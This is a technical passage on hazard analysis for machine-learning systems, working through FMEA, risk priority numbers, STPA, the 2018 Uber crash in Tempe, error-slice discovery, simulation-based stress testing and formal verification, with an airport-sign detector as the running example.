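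| Splitting the data | Images from one taxi run go into both the training set and the test set | The measured miss rate is too low | Put each taxi run entirely into one set |
| Training | There are too few low-sun images to learn from | The detector misses signs in low sun | A minimum number of images for each condition, and a separate miss rate for each |
| Conversion | Less precise weights change borderline answers | The detector misses signs, reports false ones or becomes unstable | Run the same images through both versions and compare the answers |

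Developers can use the product FMEA to decide which controls matter most. If a late alert were more serious than a spurious one, the rule for labelling distant signs would deserve more effort than finding red vehicles to add to the dataset. The process FMEA gives the product table more specific causes. For example, "insufficient training data" becomes "no minimum number of low-sun images", which the developers can correct and an assessor can check.

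A bad split is easy to overlook in a product FMEA because it doesn't change how the detector behaves. It makes the test too easy, so the safety engineers use a miss rate that is too low. Assessors would therefore need both the test results and a record of how the developers split the data.

Conversion also requires knowledge of the hardware. Forsberg and colleagues warn that some AI chips use approximate computing, which accepts small calculation errors to save energy or improve performance. The system's designers have to know whether a chip uses approximate computing and whether it could affect their application. A test on an ordinary desktop computer might not reveal the problem.

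Schmitt and colleagues present their template as one part of a wider safety case and acknowledge that they have yet to demonstrate its benefits in practice. Some of its controls don't match the failures listed beside them. For example, when a model performs poorly because developers chose unsuitable features from the data, the template recommends documenting how they transformed the data. Good records would help developers investigate the problem but wouldn't prevent it.

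### Risk priority numbers in a medical workflow

An FMEA can also cover the way people use a model. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) analyse a simplified workflow in which a hospital produces a scan, a model processes it to find tumours, and a physician interprets the result and decides on treatment. The analysis follows a method from radiation oncology that combines a process map, an FMEA and a fault tree. It begins after the hospital has acquired the model, so it doesn't cover labelling or training.

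They score each cause of failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D). A high D means that people are unlikely to notice the failure. The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three:

RPN = O × S × D

Five of their results show how this works. The scores are illustrations and don't come from hospital data.

| Failure and cause | O | S | D | RPN |
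|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty prediction from a model that isn't robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty interpretation through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty prediction from improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong treatment decision through miscommunication | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Faulty prediction from a hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The model's lack of robustness has the highest RPN because Mercolli and colleagues at first assume that nobody will notice the model's mistakes. In their fault tree, however, a mistake leads to the wrong prescription only if the physician also fails to recognise it, so they would lower D in a second round. If D fell from 10 to 2, for example, the RPN would drop from 240 to 48, although the model would make just as many mistakes. The lower D is justified only while physicians examine the scans carefully. If they come to trust the model and look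 less closely, D should go up again. Mercolli and colleagues accept that a single safeguard may not be enough, and suggest that hospitals also test the model regularly on their own data.

They also ask whether it makes sense to multiply the scores at all. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. In the table, improper input has an RPN of 30 and miscommunication has 20. If the hospital had numbered the first severity level 3 instead of 5, improper input would score 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 and rank below miscommunication, even though the risks would be the same.

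The scales also compress large differences in probability. An occurrence score of 1 means that a failure happens less than 0.01 per cent of the time, and a score of 10 means more than 5 per cent, so a tenfold rise in the score represents at least a 500-fold rise in frequency. On the detectability scale, the chance that a failure goes unnoticed rises from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5, a factor of at least 2,000.

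Suppose two failures have the same severity. One has O = 10 and D = 1, and the other has O = 1 and D = 10, so their RPNs are equal. At the limiting probabilities for these scores, the first failure occurs undetected 5 times in a million (0.05 × 0.0001), and the second 20 times in a million (0.0001 × 0.2). The second is four times as likely to occur undetected, even though it has the same RPN.

A hospital that used the RPN to choose improvements could also be misled. Lowering the non-robust model's occurrence score from 3 to 2 would reduce its RPN by a third, to 160, while lowering its detection score from 10 to 9 would reduce it by only a tenth, to 216. These reductions depend on the starting scores and don't show which improvement would protect more patients.

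Scoring is also subjective, which Mercolli and colleagues warn can make the numbers vary widely. They recommend that people from several professions agree on the scores. Even a single team can score similar events differently. For example, the workflow lists a faulty model output again as a cause of faulty interpretation, with O = 6, S = 10 and D = 2. The resulting RPN is 120, half that of the non-robust model that could have produced the output.

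An RPN can still help a team choose what to discuss first, if the team keeps the three scores visible and doesn't dismiss a severe failure because its RPN is low. Where engineers have real probabilities, they should multiply those instead of the scores. The sign detector doesn't need an RPN, because aviation sets a probability limit for each severity class and engineers can compare a hazard's estimated probability with that limit.

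### Whether the list is complete

Guide words cover the kinds of deviation well. The constituent can fail to confirm a sign, or confirm it late or in the wrong place, and it takes some effort to think of an error that doesn't fit any row in the sign detector's table. Guide words cover the inputs that cause these deviations much less well. "Absent" applies equally to a sign missed in low sun, behind a fuel truck or under snow, but it doesn't help an analyst think of any of these conditions.

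The effects of a failure also depend on the scene. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that it is difficult to find a complete or even representative set of scenes in which to examine these effects for a driverless vehicle. An analyst who pictures a missed sign on an empty taxiway may underestimate the effects of missing it when another aircraft is crossing.

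CV-HAZOP reduces this problem by applying guide words to the scene, but can't remove it. The checklist has grown since its first version, to more than 1,000 entries according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. Hazards can also combine. The 289 entries relevant to stereo vision form more than 41,000 pairs, and a detector that handles low sun and wet tarmac separately may still fail when the sun reflects off the wet tarmac. A dataset that covered every entry separately could contain none of these combinations.

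The table also covers only wrong outputs, but a correct alert could still cause harm, for example if the crew braked hard with another aircraft close behind. STPA is better suited to finding such hazards.

Developers can check the table against experience by assigning every error from testing and service to a row. An error that doesn't fit any row means a failure mode is missing. If all the errors fit, the categories are probably adequate, but they don't show whether the misses in the "absent" row share one cause or have many.

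## Finding hazards that arise without a component failure

An FMEA starts with a component failure, so it can miss accidents in which every component works as specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors normally also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

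System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying in advance how accidents could happen without a component failure. It treats safety as a control problem, in which a person or machine gives commands, receives feedback and has to keep the system within safe limits. Control can fail because a part breaks, but also because a pilot has a mistaken belief or two controllers give conflicting commands.

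### The four steps applied to the crew alert

The analysis begins with the losses to prevent, such as injuries, deaths or damage to the aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. Two of the handbook's hazards apply to the airport-sign detector: the aircraft leaves its designated taxiway, or it comes too close to something on the ground. A missed sign is only one possible cause of these hazards, not a hazard itself, and analysts who start with it may overlook other causes.

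In the second step, analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Air traffic control gives the crew a taxi clearance, and the crew steers and brakes the aircraft. The crew gets feedback from the view outside, the instruments and the alert. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the situation. A pilot's process model might include the belief that the taxiway ahead is open, which could be false even if nothing on the aircraft has failed.

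The third step is to find unsafe control actions. A controller can create a hazard by not giving a command, by giving it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or by stopping it too soon or too late. Analysts must list each unsafe action with the situation that makes it unsafe, since hard braking is useful after landing but dangerous during take-off. They list it even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis.

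Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. The table gives loss scenarios for the crew's braking, and in all of them the detector and the warning system meet their requirements.

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The crew doesn't brake as the aircraft approaches a prohibited area | The system has switched itself off in low sun, as designed. The crew takes the silence to mean that there is no sign | Show clearly in the cockpit when the system is unavailable |
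| The crew stops on a runway that the aircraft is crossing | The system correctly reports a sign on the far side. The crew brakes at once, in the path of a landing aircraft | Train crews to clear the runway before stopping, and test how they respond to an alert there |
| The crew brakes too late | The alert arrives within its time limit, but the pilot is reading a checklist and needs five seconds to respond | Base the time limit on measured responses from distracted pilots |
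| The crew releases the brakes too soon | The sign passes out of the camera's view as the aircraft gets close. The alert ends, and the crew thinks the danger is over | Keep the alert on until the aircraft stops or turns away |

In the late-braking scenario, the pilot takes longer to react than the three seconds the design allows. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 15 metres further for every extra second. If the constituent uses its full 1.2 seconds and the pilot then takes five, the aircraft stops about 30 metres past the sign. The FMEA's "late" row doesn't cover this because it applies only when the constituent takes longer than 1.2 seconds, whereas here the mistake is in the requirement itself.

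Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, and cost much less. They are promoting their own method, though, and they refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it. A stronger test would be to have independent teams analyze the same system, then compare their results with later accidents.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe control action provably complete, but this applies only to the categories. Analysts still have to think of the runway crossing or the distracted pilot themselves. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because new practitioners can get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

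STPA can show that a missed sign leaves the pilot with a false belief, but not which images the detector will miss. It also doesn't give probabilities, so it doesn't replace the FMEA of the sign detector. The fault tree excludes crew error, so it can't include the distracted pilot, but that scenario is still useful because it leads to a new requirement.

### How a perception error became a death in Tempe

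On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with a self-driving system that Uber was developing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

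The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's class and previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an object in the class "other" would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

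| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
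| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

None of these predictions had her crossing the road. Her positions over the previous four seconds would have shown that she was getting closer to the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them. Uber also hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

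The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash within Uber's limits on automatic braking. The car could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and its braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum.

Uber had also added a one-second delay before braking in emergencies that called for harder braking than these limits allowed, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator was expected to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as permitted only if this could prevent the collision. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It was travelling at 39 mph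 when it hit her.

The delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. By the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking immediately within Uber's limits would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Recognising the danger two seconds earlier would have helped much more.

Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system disabled both whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research tested a real car with a dummy and also found that the system either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

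The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of risk as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, although people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Uber seldom reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators, but in less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, so it had good reason to doubt that they were always watching the road.

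An FMEA of the classifier would probably have included "wrong class". But mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle need not be dangerous, since a car should avoid both. The mistake became deadly because of how the rest of the system responded to it. An STPA would have listed the operator taking over as a control action, and analysts would then have had to identify what feedback would prompt the operator to do so. This is easy to see in hindsight, and the crash doesn't prove that an STPA would have prevented it. Uber already trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew about the hazard but didn't design the software for it.

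Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes. This makes wrong classifications less harmful but not less frequent. Uber also removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's systems on, returned to two operators and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

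### What machine-learning practitioners thought of both methods

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then discussed each method for ten minutes and considered how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before. The interviewer alternated the order of the methods to avoid favouring either.

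Participants liked FMEA's fixed sequence of steps, and some already did something similar. They could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers about postcodes where poorer people live. But they doubted they could list them all, and some found it hard to divide a large model into functions. They also noticed that FMEA doesn't prompt analysts to consider how people interact with the system.

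STPA helped participants think about those interactions because it starts with the people affected and what they could lose. One participant thought it would show how a model fits into a larger decision. Others struggled to decide where the control structure should end, and worried that feedback loops would oversimplify social relationships. The participants had too little time to give useful opinions on loss scenarios.

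The main obstacles to adoption were organisational. Product teams earn recognition for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. One product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". STPA would be harder to introduce because it was less familiar and required more cooperation between teams. Participants wanted concrete evidence that it worked before committing to it.

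These are first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering. They help explain why a company might not adopt either method, but they don't show which one finds more hazards, since nobody completed an analysis.

### When a model has no fixed function

Some participants asked how either method would work for a model with no defined application, or with many, such as a large language model. This is a serious problem for any analysis that starts with a component's function. The sign detector always has a right answer, because each image either contains a No Entry sign or doesn't. A language model can summarise a maintenance report, write a poem or draft a letter, and people may accept many different answers to the same request.

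Suppose the maintenance report mentions a worn brake and the model's summary leaves it out. The summary may be fine for a manager tracking costs but dangerous for a mechanic deciding whether the aircraft can fly. Analysts can't say whether the omission is a failure until they know who will use the summary and why.

Pai's formula for the probability of failure has the same difficulty, because it requires a definition of "wrong" and a reasonably stable mix of inputs, and a general-purpose model may have neither. In an STPA, analysts could still start with a loss, such as a crash caused by a worn brake, but they couldn't draw the control structure without knowing whether the model advises a mechanic, orders parts or has nothing to do with aircraft.

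Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes assessing each intended use separately. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose. In the same way, Khlaaf argues, assessors should give a general-purpose model an ODD for each application. The ODD has five categories:

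- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including users, data labellers and the people the model makes decisions about
- the part of the system where a problem could arise, such as its training data or interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data, money and equipment

Assessors consider how different factors could combine to create hazards, rate each hazard by severity and frequency, and add mitigations until the remaining risk is acceptable. One of Khlaaf's examples is a worker who suffers mental distress from labelling hateful material used to train a model. This can happen without any failure in the model, so an FMEA of its outputs would miss it.

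Khlaaf goes further and argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI because engineers developed it for random hardware failures. This is too broad, because the sign detector's FMEA lists ways its output can be wrong, whether or not they occur randomly. Khlaaf is right, however, that examining one component can't reveal hazards that arise from the whole system, and recommends additional methods, including STPA.

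Specifying what a model will be used for solves much of the problem of defining its functions. If the model's job is to summarise maintenance reports for mechanics, leaving out an unrepaired defect is a clear failure mode, and developers can measure how often it happens. But a broad use such as "productivity and education" would leave the required output almost as vague as before, so the assessment depends on how narrowly someone defines the use.

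The proposal also requires a lot of work, because Khlaaf wants assessors to go through all the categories and subcategories and consider how they interact. Even for a single application, the main subcategories of the other four categories produce more than 6,000 combinations. Many would be irrelevant, but assessors would still have to identify which ones.

Estimating frequency is a more basic difficulty. The risk rating depends on frequency, but Khlaaf leaves the method for estimating it outside the paper's scope. Assessors could rate the severity of a missed defect fairly confidently and still have to guess how often the model would miss one.

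An assessment for one use also does not cover other uses. If the mechanics start asking the same model how tightly to fasten a bolt, the company would need to block such questions or assess that use too.

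## Searching data and simulation for unknown failures

FMEA, HAZOP and STPA all depend on somebody thinking of the condition in which a system fails. The sign detector's FMEA lists red vehicles as something the detector might mistake for a sign, but an analyst could easily overlook the case of a red fire engine parked behind a real sign, where the sign's edge might be hard to pick out. Developers can also look for failures without guessing them first, by searching the model's test results, a simulation or the mathematics of the network.

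### Grouping a model's errors

An error slice is a group of inputs that share a recognisable feature and on which the model does much worse than average. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines the search for these slices. A program takes a trained model and a labelled dataset, and returns groups whose average error exceeds the dataset's by a chosen margin. The groups should also be coherent, so that a person can say what their members have in common. The dataset has to be separate from the training data, because a deep network gets nearly all its training examples right, which leaves few errors to group.

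Suppose developers test the sign detector on 10,000 images of signs. Its recall, the share of signs it finds, is 98 per cent. Three per cent of the images show a red vehicle behind the sign.

| Images | Number | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red vehicle behind the sign | 300 | 90 | 70% |
| All others | 9,700 | 110 | 98.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

The slice has 3 per cent of the images but 45 per cent of the misses. Anyone who looked only at overall recall would have no reason to suspect the slice, because excluding it would raise recall by less than one percentage point. The vehicle is also likely to stay in place during an approach, so the misses would occur in consecutive images, and the twelve-image confirmation step can't correct consecutive misses.

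This table is easy to produce if someone has recorded what is behind each sign, but usually nobody has. *HiBug2* (2025) describes two kinds of program that work without such records. Older programs convert each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers, and then group errors that are close together. A person or a captioning program has to work out what the images in each group have in common, and often there is nothing clear. Newer programs tag every image with attributes such as weather or background, then search for combinations of tags with many errors. These groups are easier to describe, but the search can't find a feature that the tags don't cover.

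In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a third approach. A language model proposes conditions in ordinary words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using general knowledge and descriptions of images in the dataset. A second model scores how well each object fits the condition. The program keeps the condition only if errors become more common as the fit gets closer.

To test the new program, three researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 public images and defined 21 slices for object detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices and to a similar set for another task. On average, 73 per cent of the new program's ten top-ranked objects for a slice belonged to it, compared with 63 per cent for *HiBug2*. The new program also proposed fewer slices, 102 instead of 3,666. A language model judged that 74 per cent of the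 102 matched a known slice, compared with 36 per cent of the 3,666.

This test was easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's answer with the correct one wherever an error didn't belong to a known slice. A developer's own data would still contain scattered errors like these, and some of them would look like slices.

### Whether a slice is real

Random errors form clusters too. If a detector misses 20 of 1,000 sign images at random, a group of 30 images has about a 2 per cent chance of containing three or more misses. That would be fairly good evidence of a problem if the developers had chosen the group in advance. But a program that examined 3,666 groups of this size would find more than 70 such groups by chance. Developers therefore need to correct for the number of groups they examined, and preferably check any suspect groups on new images.

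Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied what people conclude from slices. They showed 15 computer science students groups of images used to test an object detector. Some groups came from two slice-discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the others were random selections of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the model did badly, and the researchers found enough matching images to check 136 of them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

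Only 51 per cent of the descriptions were correct. The rate was 73 per cent for Domino, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot and 35 per cent for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice were correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices, so coherence was a poor guide to correctness. The three students who saw each slice agreed about what it showed for only a quarter of the slices.

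Johnson and colleagues suggest as a reason that the programs look for errors, so a slice may contain the few snowy photographs the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. A developer who sees twenty missed signs with red vehicles behind them should therefore find other images with red vehicles, including ones where the detector succeeded. The study was small and the programs are several years old, but newer programs also select for errors, so this check is still necessary.

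No program can find a slice that isn't in the data. *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues' final summary of the EU-funded project on approving machine learning, recommends using the trained model's behaviour to improve the dataset, alongside requirements derived from the ODD. If nobody photographed a sign with a fire engine behind it, developers have to create that scene, and simulation is usually the cheapest way.

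### Searching a simulation for likely failures

Running a simulator at random is a slow way to find rare failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that the search is also difficult because a long run can unfold in an enormous number of ways and a system may have several unrelated failure modes. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that disturbs the simulated system until it fails. Developers must supply a definition of failure, a disturbance model that gives the probability of each disturbance, and an objective that determines which failures the program prioritizes.

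For the sign detector, a failure could be an approach in which the constituent doesn't confirm the sign. Suppose the disturbance model contains only low sun, which affects 2 per cent of approaches and lasts for the whole approach, and vibration, which blurs each image independently with a probability of 0.1. The detector misses the sign in any image affected by either. Confirmation requires six detections in twelve images, so seven misses cause a failure.

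- An approach with low sun and no blur has a probability of 0.02 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.0056.
- An approach with no low sun and blur in seven particular images has a probability of 0.98 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.00000006.

Both paths end in failure, but the first is nearly 100,000 times more likely, so AST should prefer it. The program scores each path by adding the logarithms of its disturbances' probabilities, which gives about −5.2 for the first and −16.7 for the second, and searches for the highest score. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program also learns from runs that don't fail, because it receives a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so a near miss scores better than an uneventful run.

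*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and a failure is a collision between them. The disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Its standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance. The researchers meant this as an upper limit on what a safety specification would allow, and did not measure a real sensor.

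Adaptive stress testing (AST) was compared with random runs and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a model to generate sequences of position errors, keeps the 30 per cent of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those and repeats.

| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
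| Random | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both searches found collisions that random testing had missed, but AST did badly at finding likely failures, which is its purpose. If the runs were about equally long, the difference of 1,380 in log-probability means that the disturbances in a typical AST collision were around 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than those in a typical DiFS collision. AST also tended to repeat one pattern of failure. DiFS found only nine collisions, four of which the truck couldn't have avoided by braking. The other five were planner failures and are probably more useful to a safety engineer than hundreds of AST's collisions.

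A search can also find failures that depend on unrealistic disturbances. In earlier tests of ships' collision-avoidance systems, the search program controlled another ship's acceleration at every step, so that ship could continually steer towards the vessel under test. Sitorus and colleagues let the program choose only a series of waypoints, and they penalise abrupt changes of course. This makes the collisions more believable, but it may exclude the erratic behaviour of some real captains.

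### Whether simulated failures recur in the real world

A simulator can miss a failure that occurs in reality or show one that doesn't. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these errors false confidence and false alarms. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving. Only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as both sensor data and vehicle behaviour, so most could not connect a difference in the images to a difference in the driving.

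Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, produced both kinds of error with a small model car. They built a digital copy of the car and its indoor tracks, then ran the same driving systems in the physical and digital versions. They counted a collision or a lane departure as a failure.

| Driving system and test | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
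|---|---|---|
| Camera-based network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate perception and planning modules, same track | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers then gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, bypassing its perception. It completed all eight real runs, so perception had caused its earlier failures. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data produced the same number of failures as real-world testing in all three tests. The samples are small and come from a toy-sized car, but they show that a simulator can overstate one system's failures and understate another's on the same track.

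Other experiments found better agreement between simulation and reality. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes 11,160 simulated drone flights with varied commands, timing and conditions. The flights exposed eight real faults, only one of which the drone's developers had found in 18 months of ordinary testing. The researchers tried to reproduce six of the faults in real flights and succeeded with four, including one that nearly caused a crash. The other two involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the simulator represented poorly.

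*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a full-size self-driving car with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track and 6.7 per cent were not. These missed failures are more worrying than the false alarms, because developers are unlikely to track-test cases that were safe in simulation.

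Averaging these results into a general success rate for simulation would be a mistake. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) explained that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. The drone's faults were mostly in how it handled commands, whereas the sign detector's faults are likely to depend on light. The sign detector's developers should therefore trust simulation less, and check some of the simulated failures by photographing similar conditions at a real airport.

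They could also repeat each failing test in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a real defect if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes false alarms caused by one simulator's quirks. It doesn't prevent false confidence, since all three might understate glare, and it could discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

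### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a specified range, or to find an input for which the statement is false, whereas a test checks one input at a time.

A toy detector receives two brightness values, a and b, and reports a sign if max(0, 2a − b) − 0.5 is above zero. For an image with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the result is 0.7, so it reports a sign. If each value can change by up to 0.1, the worst case is a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, which gives 0.4. This proves that the detector finds the sign in all of the infinitely many images in that range. If each value can change by up to 0.3, the worst case is a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, which gives −0.2. The proof then fails, and developers have a specific image that the detector gets wrong.

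A real network contains many of these "max" steps, and each either passes its value on or outputs zero, so thirty steps have more than a billion combinations. Verification tools can rule out many of them without checking each one, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an early success with small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. A tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of how these networks avoid other aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that this kind of verification also requires the network's weights, which a supplier may keep secret.

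Researchers compare newer neural-network verification tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams entered, and the organisers ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost. Teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final tests, so they couldn't adjust a tool to particular problems. One set was based on the object detector YOLO and used images of only 52 by 52 pixels, while a 12-megapixel photograph has more than 4,000 times as many pixels (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition, in Lisbon, again compared the tools' speed and how well they coped with larger problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal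 verification is not yet applicable to large detection models.

Faster tools would not make the requirement easier to state. It is easy to write "report a sign in every image that differs from this one by at most 2 per cent in each pixel" mathematically, but hard to write "report a sign in every image that contains one", because someone would have to define all those images. Signs can be faded, tilted or half hidden, and people may disagree about whether a few red pixels in the distance count. Developers train a network on examples because they can't write this definition.

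Verification tools can instead prove that the answer stays the same under small changes to particular images, a property called local robustness. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that this is all anyone can verify for learned object detectors. Such a proof doesn't cover most of what could go wrong at an airport. Low sun can change much of an image by far more than 2 per cent, and a fire engine changes everything around the sign. The proof also shows only that the answer is stable, so if the detector misses the sign in the original image, a tool may prove that it misses it in all the similar ones.

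Developers could make the range more meaningful by varying physical quantities, such as the camera's position, instead of individual pixels. They would need a mathematical model of how the camera turns a scene into an image, and the proof would apply to the real aircraft only as far as that model is accurate.

### What happens after a search finds a failure

Suppose new photographs confirm that the sign detector misses signs in front of red vehicles. The FMEA already has a row for signs that the constituent doesn't confirm, so the engineers add a cause to that row. They also have to reconsider the row's severity, because a vehicle behind the sign may be standing in the prohibited area, and a pilot who gets no alert could hit it. The engineers might need a separate row with a higher severity for this case.

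Next they have to choose what to change:

- **Narrow the ODD.** This is practical for low sun, which the system can predict from the time and the aircraft's heading. It is less practical here, because the crew can't know in advance where vehicles will be parked. The airport could forbid parking behind signs, but someone would have to enforce the rule.
- **Collect or reweight data.** Zhang and colleagues tried this with a detector that missed bicycles partly hidden by people. Further training on all bicycle images raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 per cent. Giving more weight to images from the slice raised it to 33.6 per cent.
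- **Change the design.** The system could compare the aircraft's position with an airport map, which would work whatever was behind the sign.

A search may also expose a missing requirement. In one fault from the drone tests, the drone ignored a command, given during take-off, to return to its launch point. The developers realised that nobody had specified how it should respond. The researchers turned the failing runs into small fault trees, each showing the smallest combination of conditions that seemed to cause the failure. Safety engineers could compare these with their own fault tree to find combinations they had missed.

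### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

AST's 94.6 per cent is the success rate of the search, not the truck's failure rate. The program selects disturbances that cause failures, so its runs are deliberately unrepresentative. In the sign detector example, AST might learn to create low sun on every approach. Every run would then fail, although low sun affects only 2 per cent of real approaches.

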